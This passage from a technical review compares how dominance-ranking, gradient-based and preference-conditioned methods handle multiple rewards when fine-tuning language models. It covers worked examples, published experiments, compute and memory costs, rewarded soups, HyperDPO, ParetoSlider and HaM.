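| ParetoPO, minus the group average | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.69 |
| POLPO | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −1.08 |
| Sign-agreement filter | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Smallest advantage (PAMA) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

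(The MGDA row assumes that the model has one adjustable score per response. GD²PO, which uses the sign filter, would also halve its coefficients because it kept half of the group.)

Sorting puts a, b and c in layer 1, so layers alone reinforce the specialists, b and c, as much as the compromise, a. ParetoPO favors a only because it breaks ties within a layer by a weighted sum. A gradient method can't reproduce the layers, because no choice of weights treats a, b and c alike. It can't reproduce the filter either, because its coefficients for b and c add up to 0.5 whenever its weights sum to one, so they can't both be zero.

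The rules differ more once training has nearly eliminated d. If the numbers above are the rewards themselves and a, b and c are now equally likely, the policy averages (0.5, 0.33). None of the three responses dominates another, so layers alone and POLPO stop changing the policy, although always giving a would score (1, 0.5). The weighted sum now has coefficients of 0.33 for a and −0.17 for each specialist, and MGDA has 0.33, −0.20 and −0.13. Both move the policy towards the compromise, as do the sign filter and PAMA's rule, which still reinforce only a.

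*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) notes that a zero MGDA update means the model is Pareto stationary, but a zero update from a dominance-based method shows only that no sampled response dominates another.

A developer who wants a specialist can get one from a weighted sum. Here *b* scores highest if the first reward's preference weight is above 0.75, and *c* scores highest if it is below 1/3. The sign filter and PAMA's rule favor *a* regardless of the preference weights.

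But they don't favor every compromise. If a scored only (0.1, 0.1), an even mix of b and c would average (0.25, 0.25) and beat it, and an equally weighted sum would favor the specialists. The sign filter would reinforce a at first, because d pulls the group's average down. Once d became rare, a would fall below average on both rewards and the filter would discourage it.

### Can a dominance update lower a reward?

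A small enough MGDA step never lowers a reward if the gradients are exact. Ranking by layers doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three equally likely responses score (10, 1), (9, 0) and (0, 10). The first dominates the second, and the third is incomparable with both. Ranking by layers reinforces the first and third equally and discourages the second. The average first reward falls because the probability taken from the second response, which scores 9, is split equally between the first, which scores 10, and the third, which scores 0. ParetoPO's tie-break makes this drop smaller but doesn't remove it.

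POLPO moves probability from the second response to the first and leaves the third alone, which raises both rewards. When all responses are equally likely and have separate scores, POLPO can't lower any reward, because its update amounts to moving probability from dominated responses to the ones that dominate them.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* states a lemma that ParetoPO's expected update never opposes a direction that improves every reward. By Farkas's lemma, the update would then have to be a weighted sum of the reward gradients with non-negative weights. Layers alone don't produce such a sum. In the four-response example, taking 4 percentage points of probability from each of b and c and giving 7 to a and 1 to d raises the two average rewards by 0.035 and 0.005. The layers' update opposes this change because it only penalizes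 d, which the change makes more likely.

### What only gradients can see

Rules based on scores treat responses as separate things, but in a real model, making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. With v_n as the gradient of log π(y_n | x), the inner product of two reward gradients is

$$g_1^{\top} g_2 = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{N} A_n^1 A_m^2\; v_n^{\top} v_m.$$

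The terms with n = m depend on whether the two rewards agree on a given response. The other terms also depend on how different responses share parameters, which cannot be inferred from any ranking of scores.

One update can improve two rewards even when they conflict on individual responses. In the four-response example, the gradients conflict slightly when each response has its own score, with a cosine of −0.18. Now suppose the model has a single parameter that raises a, b and c together at d's expense. Increasing it improves both rewards, so their gradients point in the same direction, although the rewards still conflict on b and c. The sign filter would discard b and c, the two specialists, even though reinforcing either one would improve both rewards.

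The gradients can also conflict when neither prompt involves a trade-off. Suppose refusing and complying are equally helpful on a dangerous prompt, but refusing is more harmless. On a medical prompt, answering and refusing are equally harmless, but answering is more helpful. Each prompt then has a response that dominates the other. But if one parameter sets how often the model refuses on both prompts, raising it improves harmlessness and lowers helpfulness, so the two gradients are opposite. A sorting method would find no conflict within either prompt, but its updates for the two prompts would cancel out. MGDA would detect the conflict but couldn't resolve it without parameters that distinguish the prompts.

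Two experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness suggest that the first case occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues, who introduced GD²PO, found that the two rewards conflicted on some responses throughout training. Fang and colleagues, training on the same kind of prompts with what appear to be the same reward models, recorded no gradient conflicts when they summed the gradients. The comparison is loose because the base models differed.

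In small batches, though, the terms with n = m can outweigh the rest. A gradient method then mostly measures whether the rewards agree on individual responses, which the advantages already show.

### What only sorting provides

Layers don't depend on the scale of a reward, so multiplying the second reward in the four-response example by 10 leaves them unchanged. After this rescaling, the weighted sum favors c most, with a coefficient of 7, and discourages b. MGDA does the opposite, with coefficients of 1.10 for b and −0.45 for c. But dividing each reward by its standard deviation, as GDPO does, also removes the effect of this kind of rescaling, so sorting has a unique advantage only when the distortion is non-linear.

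The ParetoPO paper also proves that the method's advantages have a maximum size that doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, which helps keep updates stable. With eight attempts per question, the maximum is 8.25. Ordinary GRPO has a lower maximum, because a standardized value in a group of eight can't exceed √7 ≈ 2.65.

Sorting doesn't need a differentiable loss, but this matters less in reinforcement learning, where a policy gradient differentiates the probability of a response, not the reward. Either approach can therefore use a pass-or-fail test as a reward. The difference matters more when a developer selects or evolves whole models. Sorting can then use any measurement of a model, including one that can't be computed from a single response, such as how varied its answers are, and it needs no backward pass.

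### How close do experiments come to a fair test?

No published experiment seems to compare dominance ranking with MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad on the same language-model task and budget. The ParetoPO and POLPO papers include no such gradient method as a baseline. Xu and colleagues compare GPDPO only with GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO, and the GD²PO paper uses only GRPO and GDPO as baselines. Guo and colleagues gave every method 48 GPU-hours, but each of their gradient baselines trained on a single preference objective.

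Fang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two approaches. They trained the same model for 100 steps with several gradient rules and with GD²PO's sign filter, which is a conflict rule but not a dominance ranking. PCGrad and CAGrad beat the filter, mainly on harmlessness. Adding the gradients also beat it, so resolving conflicts can't explain the lead. Aligned-MTL, which transforms the gradients to align them better, scored 5.07 for helpfulness and 6.50 for harmlessness, against the filter's 5.17 and 6.46.

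In this test, the filter itself raised the average of the two scores by only 0.01 over GDPO, which keeps every response. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, with two other models, the gains were 0.05 and 0.10.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* has the cleanest test of the coefficients alone. GRPO with POLPO's coefficients did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on short Python problems. But in the FizzBuzz task, dominance helped with the loss held fixed. When pass-rate rankings replaced dominance, POLPO's loss needed more samples for two of the three pairs of numbers, and for the third pair, two of five runs never reached a 90% chance of a perfect program.

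The paper's tests on MathIF, a set of mathematics problems with extra instructions, show that the choice of rule can change what a model learns. These are the results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, without a reasoning stage before its answer:

| Method | All instructions followed (%) | Correct answer (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all checks | 55.7 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 76.0 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
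| POLPO | 81.4 | 26.9 | 21.4 |

POLPO produced a model that followed instructions better but was worse at mathematics. GRPO with a pass-rate reward changed the model in the same direction, so most of the change seems to come from giving credit for partial success, which both methods do. The differences in the last column are within sampling error for 420 problems.

### Dynamic reward weighting

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* tests a hypervolume-guided method and a gradient-based one, but neither is typical of its family, so the paper is not quite the missing comparison between the two approaches.

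The hypervolume-guided method trains on a weighted sum with fixed preference weights and multiplies it by

$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta HV),$$

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint added on validation data. ParetoPO's first stage uses a smoothed version of this factor. It doesn't rank responses or change the trade-off between rewards, and under GRPO it should cancel.

The gradient-based method starts with equal weights and updates them by

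$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp(\eta I_i / \mu)}{\sum_k w_k \exp(\eta I_k / \mu)}, \qquad I_i = g_i^{\top} \sum_k g_k,$$

where η is the learning rate and μ limits how fast the weights change. A reward gains weight if its gradient is long and agrees with the others. This can be the opposite of what MGDA does. For the gradients (3, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), I₁ is 7.2 and I₂ is −0.8, so weight moves to the first reward, whereas MGDA puts 79% of the weight on the second.

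The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards for correctness, conciseness and clarity. Each cell below gives accuracy (%), response length in tokens and clarity (%), averaged over the non-dominated checkpoints of a run:

| Algorithm | Equal weights, setup 1 | With hypervolume factor, setup 1 | Equal weights, setup 2 | Gradient-based weights, setup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
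| GRPO | 83.2 / 687 / 93.5 | 82.5 / 683 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 861 / 96.0 | 83.6 / 650 / 98.0 |
| REINFORCE | 79.8 / 872 / 99.4 | 78.8 / 837 / 97.8 | 76.0 / 1,336 / 85.0 | 80.2 / 1,202 / 86.8 |
| RLOO | 82.0 / 720 / 94.0 | 82.3 / 639 / 95.5 | 82.0 / 847 / 93.7 | 82.0 / 701 / 98.0 |

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Setup 2 has a decaying learning rate and almost no clipping. The two methods can't be compared across setups, because changing the setup alone lengthened the equal-weights GRPO model's responses from 687 to 861 tokens.

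The hypervolume factor did not consistently help. Across three algorithms and three sets of preference weights, it improved all three measures in four of nine cases. One of the four used GRPO, where the factor should have no effect, yet accuracy rose by 1.8 points and responses became 82 tokens shorter. Differences of this size may therefore be noise between runs.

Gradient-based weights did at least as well as equal weights on every measure, but the reason is unclear. The method soon cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2, lower than in any fixed-weight baseline, yet it produced the shortest responses in the GRPO setup. The GRPO baselines with conciseness weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.375 produced responses of 831, 861 and 842 tokens, so this weight had little visible effect on length.

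The paper's reimplementation of PAMA solved only 34–38% of the problems and wrote about 1,930 tokens per response. Its smallest-advantage rule may explain this. If no response in a group is concise, every advantage for conciseness is zero, so the smallest advantage is never positive and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that starts with long answers could therefore keep writing them.

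Further tests covered two mathematics datasets, a task about writing database queries that resist attacks, and three more models, with the same constant learning rate for both methods. The gradient-based method had the best trade-offs overall. But in separate tests on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter responses were less accurate and both methods gained little, so dynamic weighting helped least where the rewards really conflicted.

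## What does a whole front of models cost under each approach?

A gradient method ends each training run at one policy, and so does dominance ranking in reinforcement learning. The cost of a front therefore depends on how many policies it takes to cover it, and this number grows quickly with the number of rewards. If a developer spaces preference weights evenly in steps of 1/H, the number of combinations for M rewards is

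$$\binom{H + M - 1}{M - 1}.$$

| Rewards | Steps of 0.5 | Steps of 0.25 | Steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 66 |
| 4 | 10 | 35 | 286 |
| 5 | 15 | 70 | 1,001 |

With two rewards the front is a curve, with three it is a surface, and with five it can have four dimensions. Halving the spacing of a fine grid takes about twice as many policies for two rewards and about 16 times as many for five. These counts are a rough guide, because evenly spaced preference weights don't give evenly spaced policies, and rewards that rise together need fewer policies. Experiments tend to use very coarse grids. Gu and colleagues, for example, cover three rewards with 11 policies.

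### A cost model

The cost has four parts: generating responses, scoring them with reward models, running backward passes, and memory. One backward pass here means computing the gradient for one response and one loss. The table below estimates the total for a front of 7-billion-parameter policies, with 5 policies for two rewards and 70 for five. It rests on these assumptions:

- Evolution follows EvoPref, which generates 409,600 responses with a population of 32. For five rewards, the population grows to 70.
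- Offline selection follows ParetoHqD. It scores 160,000 existing responses, generates 10,000 more from each of M + 1 models, and trains each policy on about 2,400 examples, counting repeats.
- Each reinforcement learning run generates 100,000 responses and produces one policy.

| Approach | Rewards | Responses generated (thousands) | Reward-model calls (thousands) | Backward passes (thousands) | Stored gradients (GB) |
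|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 2 | 410 | 819 | 0 | 0 |
| Evolution | 5 | 896 | 4,480 | 0 | 0 |
| Offline selection | 2 | 30 | 380 | 12 | 14 |
| Offline selection | 5 | 60 | 1,100 | 168 | 14 |
| Dominance ranking | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 14 |
| Dominance ranking | 5 | 7,000 | 35,000 | 7,000 | 14 |
| Conflict-aware gradients | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| Conflict-aware gradients | 5 | 7,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 70 |

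(The last column assumes that training changes all the parameters, at two bytes each. It leaves out the model itself and the optimizer's records.)

Evolution and offline selection share work between policies, so their compute grows more slowly than the number of policies. Going from two rewards to five roughly doubles the number of responses they generate, but increases the number for the reinforcement learning methods 14-fold. But the estimate for evolution is optimistic, because non-dominated sorting is less selective with five rewards, so the search may need more generations.

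The reinforcement learning rows also assume that the developer can steer each run to a different trade-off. P-GAPO, RACO and, to some extent, ParetoPO allow this, but POLPO, MGDA and PCGrad don't because they take no preference weights.

### Where the money goes

Sorting takes almost no GPU time. Gu and colleagues report that filtering by dominance took one minute, or about 0.03% of ParetoHqD's GPU time, while generating the second-stage responses took 83.5% and fine-tuning took 16.5%. That works out to 5.6 seconds per generated response and 1.3 seconds per training example. Generating a response takes less arithmetic than training on it, but is slower because the model produces one token at a time.

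Gu and colleagues argue that total compute stays stable as the number of policies grows, because the number of generated responses depends only on the number of rewards. This holds for a few extra policies, each of which adds about 0.84 GPU-hours over the two stages. But at 56 policies, fine-tuning would take as many GPU-hours as generation. At the same rates, five rewards would require 93 GPU-hours for generation, plus 59 to fine-tune 70 policies or 838 to fine-tune 1,001.

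A standard rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass about 4. In reinforcement learning, generating a response and then training on a weighted sum of its rewards therefore takes about 8 (2 for generation, 2 for the forward pass in training and 4 for the backward pass). Computing a separate gradient for each reward adds a backward pass for every extra reward. The total is then 12 for two rewards and 24 for five, so five rewards take three times the arithmetic of the weighted sum. The running time should grow by less than that, because generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

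Reward models can take just as much compute and memory. If each of five reward models is as large as the policy, scoring a response takes another 10 operations per parameter, compared with 8 for generating the response and training on a weighted sum. Keeping the five models in memory takes 70 GB, the same as five gradients. Every approach, including the plain weighted sum, needs this compute and memory.

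### Is MGDA infeasible for large models?

He and Maghsudi argue that MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad are infeasible for large language models. Finding the best combination of n gradients requires the inner product of every pair, which takes on the order of n²d operations for a model with d parameters. With 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, this is about 10¹² operations per step. They calculate that their own method, PAMA, needs 10 operations.

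The count is correct, but 10¹² operations is a small part of a training step. A forward pass through a model of this size takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so 10¹² operations cover only 50 tokens. The paper's largest experiment used batches of 32 responses. If each response has 200 tokens, one forward pass over the batch takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and balancing the gradients adds less than 1% to that. PAMA's figure of 10 also covers only the choice of coefficients. Like any other method, PAMA still has to run forward and backward passes through the whole model.

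MGDA's main burden is computing and storing the separate gradients. Nine extra backward passes over this batch take about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 2,300 times as many as the balancing. Ten gradients take up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, far more than the 48 GB of the GPU that He and Maghsudi used. Even three rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model need 42 GB for gradients. The paper derives this memory requirement in its appendix, but its main argument is about the number of operations.

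Developers can reduce both memory use and computation by choosing the update from the gradients of the last layer alone, as GAPO does. In a 7-billion-parameter model, one transformer block has about 200 million parameters, so its gradient takes about 0.4 GB, compared with 14 GB for the whole model. Each extra backward pass can also stop after one block instead of going through all 32.

Adapters save even more memory. A rank-64 adapter on the query and value matrices of LLaMA-2 7B, a common choice, has about 34 million parameters, and its gradient takes 67 MB. But adapters only roughly halve the computation in a backward pass, because gradients still have to pass through the frozen layers.

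In their two-objective experiment, He and Maghsudi used rank-64 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model. If their adapters had the size above, balancing the two gradients would have taken about 130 million operations, around 1% of a forward pass for a single token. Full MGDA would have been practical, but they didn't run it. Fang and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each reward on a 4-billion-parameter model and ran PCGrad and CAGrad.

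### Rewarded soups: averaging the specialists

The simplest way to avoid a separate run for every trade-off is to train one policy per reward and average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start all the specialists from the same model and then use the parameters

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

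Changing λ gives a new policy without more training, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single model. The method needs one training run per reward, so five rewards take five runs instead of 70.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces a useless network, but it can work here because fine-tuning from a shared starting point keeps the specialists' parameters close together. Rame and colleagues check whether an averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the specialists' scores. They also check the much stronger hypothesis that the averaged models are Pareto optimal.

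An example with two parameters, x and y, shows how the first can hold without the second. Let the rewards be

$$J_1 = -4(x-1)^2 - y^2, \qquad J_2 = -x^2 - 4(y-1)^2.$$

The specialists are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each scores 0 on its own reward and −5 on the other. Their midpoint scores −1.25 on both rewards, well above the specialists' average of −2.5 on each. But the point (0.8, 0.8) dominates the midpoint, scoring −0.8 on both, because the first reward depends more on x and the second more on y. If both rewards had the same curvature, the line between the specialists would be the Pareto set.

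Soups come close to separately trained policies in some tests. Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with adapters to summarize text, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, soups scored 0.367, compared with 0.340 for separate weighted-sum runs. On Reddit posts, soups were slightly better, at 1.176 compared with 1.186.

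Gu and colleagues confirmed that soups save GPU time. In their comparison, eleven soups took about as much GPU time as two weighted-sum runs and had nearly the same hypervolume as five such runs.

There is less evidence for larger numbers of rewards. With four reward models for an assistant, Rame and colleagues tested only the equal average of the four specialists, which is one point on the front. All four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so they probably conflicted less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

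### HyperDPO and ParetoSlider: preference weights as an input

A single model can also learn the whole front if it receives the preference weights as an input. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) does this with DPO. Each training step draws random preference weights w, gives them to the model, and minimizes the sum of the objectives' losses weighted by w. An extra penalty ties the direction of the loss vector to w, which is meant to help with concave parts of the front.

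The model receives w through eight trainable vectors placed in front of the prompt. Two small networks turn w into a mask that multiplies these vectors, so the base model's architecture doesn't change. After training, the developer can choose any w. They can also strengthen or weaken the overall effect of fine-tuning by mixing the model's output scores with the base model's.

Ren and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured eleven points on each front:

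| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum DPO | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.169 | 26.2 |
| Rewarded soups with DPO | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 4.8 |
| HyperDPO | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.169 | 2.4 |

HyperDPO needed about an eleventh of the time of the weighted-sum method, so covering the front took no longer than a single run. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its hypervolume was practically the same as that of the separate runs, while the hypervolume for soups was about 15% lower. However, these hypervolumes come from the models' losses on held-out pairs, so they measure how well each model predicts the labels, not how helpful or harmless its own responses are.

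A second experiment had five objectives, but it used small networks that rank web pages. HyperDPO reached a hypervolume of 0.0020 in 67 minutes, while the weighted sum reached 0.0016 in 244 minutes. This time HyperDPO took about as long as three weighted-sum runs, which suggests that a larger front takes longer to learn.

Ren and colleagues write that the computation needed for separate training grows exponentially with the number of objectives, while HyperDPO's grows linearly. The experiment can't show this, because every method again produced only eleven points. For five objectives, even a coarse grid of weights in steps of 0.5 would take 15 points.

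*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning for image and video generators. For each prompt, the method draws preference weights and generates a group of images under them. Like GDPO, it standardizes each reward separately. It then computes a loss for each reward and sums the losses using the preference weights. Because it differentiates only this sum, it needs one backward pass however many rewards there are.

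Random preference weights rarely favor one reward strongly when there are many rewards. If all combinations are equally likely, some reward gets a weight above 0.8 in 40% of draws with two rewards but in only 0.8% with five. ParetoSlider therefore puts all the weight on one reward in some draws and splits it between two in others.

In the main comparison, one ParetoSlider model competed with five fixed-weight models, each trained for as many epochs as ParetoSlider. The first task was to trade photorealism against a sketch-like style, and the second was to follow an editing instruction while preserving the original image:

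| Method | Photo or sketch: hypervolume | Non-dominated points | Editing: hypervolume | Non-dominated points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 5 of 5 | 0.574 | 5 of 5 |
| Five fixed-weight models | 0.435 | 2 of 5 | 0.516 | 4 of 5 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.827 | 2 of 3 | 0.459 | 3 of 3 |
| Changing the text-guidance strength | – | – | 0.561 | 3 of 4 |

Golan and colleagues used different scorers for this evaluation than for training, which makes the results more convincing. But the two methods in the last rows, which only change how the developer uses a model, come surprisingly close to ParetoSlider. On the first task, asking for a photo, a sketch or a blend in the prompt gave 95% of ParetoSlider's hypervolume with only three points. Papers on language models should include this baseline too, since a developer can ask a model to be more cautious or briefer.

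The poor results of the fixed-weight models are harder to explain. With enough training, a fixed-weight model should do at least as well at its own preference weights as a model that must cover all of them. Training for the fixed-weight models summed the rewards before standardizing, so the reward with the larger scale may have dominated. But a version of ParetoSlider that also combined the rewards early covered a front similar to the full method's. Conditioning itself may therefore help, perhaps because a network's output tends to change gradually with its input, which fills in the middle of the front.

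### HaM: training several policies to spread out

HaM, which Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, needs no preference weights. It trains K policies together and maximizes their joint hypervolume. For two policies at (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), this is the area of two rectangles minus their overlap:

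$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 - \min(a_1, a_2)\,\min(b_1, b_2).$$

Two policies both at (0.6, 0.6) have a joint area of 0.36. Moving them apart to (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) raises it to 0.48, so the objective rewards diversity as well as quality. But a dominated policy adds no area. If one policy is at (0.6, 0.6) and another at (0.5, 0.5), a small change to the second doesn't change the area, so the second gets no training signal of its own.

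HaM's coordinates are log-likelihoods rather than expected rewards. Each one is computed for a policy on a fixed set of responses, weighted by one of the rewards, and rescaled to between 0 and 1. Training can therefore use existing responses, as in offline selection.

All K policies share one model, but each has its own output layer, or head, which turns the model's internal state into next-token probabilities. The advantage of sharing is speed, since one pass through the shared layers serves every head. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that separate adapters would take too much space, but each head of the 6.7-billion-parameter model they used has about 206 million parameters, six times as many as a rank-64 adapter.

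The general formula for the joint hypervolume has a term for every subset of the K policies, so the number of operations grows exponentially with K. For 20 policies and two rewards, that is about 42 million operations, less than 1% of those in a forward pass for one token. For the 70 policies in the cost model, it would be more than 10²¹. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a random approximation that avoids this growth, but they didn't need it for their experiments, which mostly used five policies.

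The HaM paper compares HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with separate weighted-sum models, using three pairs of rewards and three training setups. HaM's front dominated the Rewards-in-Context front in six of the nine cases, and the weighted-sum front also in six. The paper reports no hypervolumes, which is odd because HaM maximizes hypervolume.

Their plots also provide little evidence about coverage of the policy front. Each point is the average score of one policy on one cluster of similar prompts, so even a single policy can produce a front if some prompts are easier than others. A method could look better because one of its policies did well on one easy cluster.

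### Storing the models and choosing one

Adapters take little storage. 70 adapters of rank 64 add 4.7 GB to a 7-billion-parameter base model. Soups need one stored adapter per reward, and HyperDPO and ParetoSlider need one model in total. Gu and colleagues name the number of models to manage as a limitation of ParetoHqD, which keeps a separate model for every set of preference weights.

Choosing among the policies can require more responses than training one of them. Gu and colleagues test each policy on 2,000 prompts. At that rate, evaluating 70 policies takes 140,000 responses, compared with 100,000 for one of the reinforcement learning runs in the cost model. With five rewards, scoring those 140,000 responses takes 700,000 reward-model calls. Evaluating 1,001 policies would take about 2 million responses.

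Even if a model accepts preference weights, the developer still has to test several settings, because the effect of a given weight depends on the scales of the rewards. With five rewards, no single plot shows all the trade-offs.

Searching in stages would reduce the amount of testing. With five rewards, a developer could first test the 15 weight combinations in steps of 0.5, which takes 30,000 responses, and then try finer steps only around the best one. This suits soups and models that accept preference weights, because each new policy needs testing but no training.
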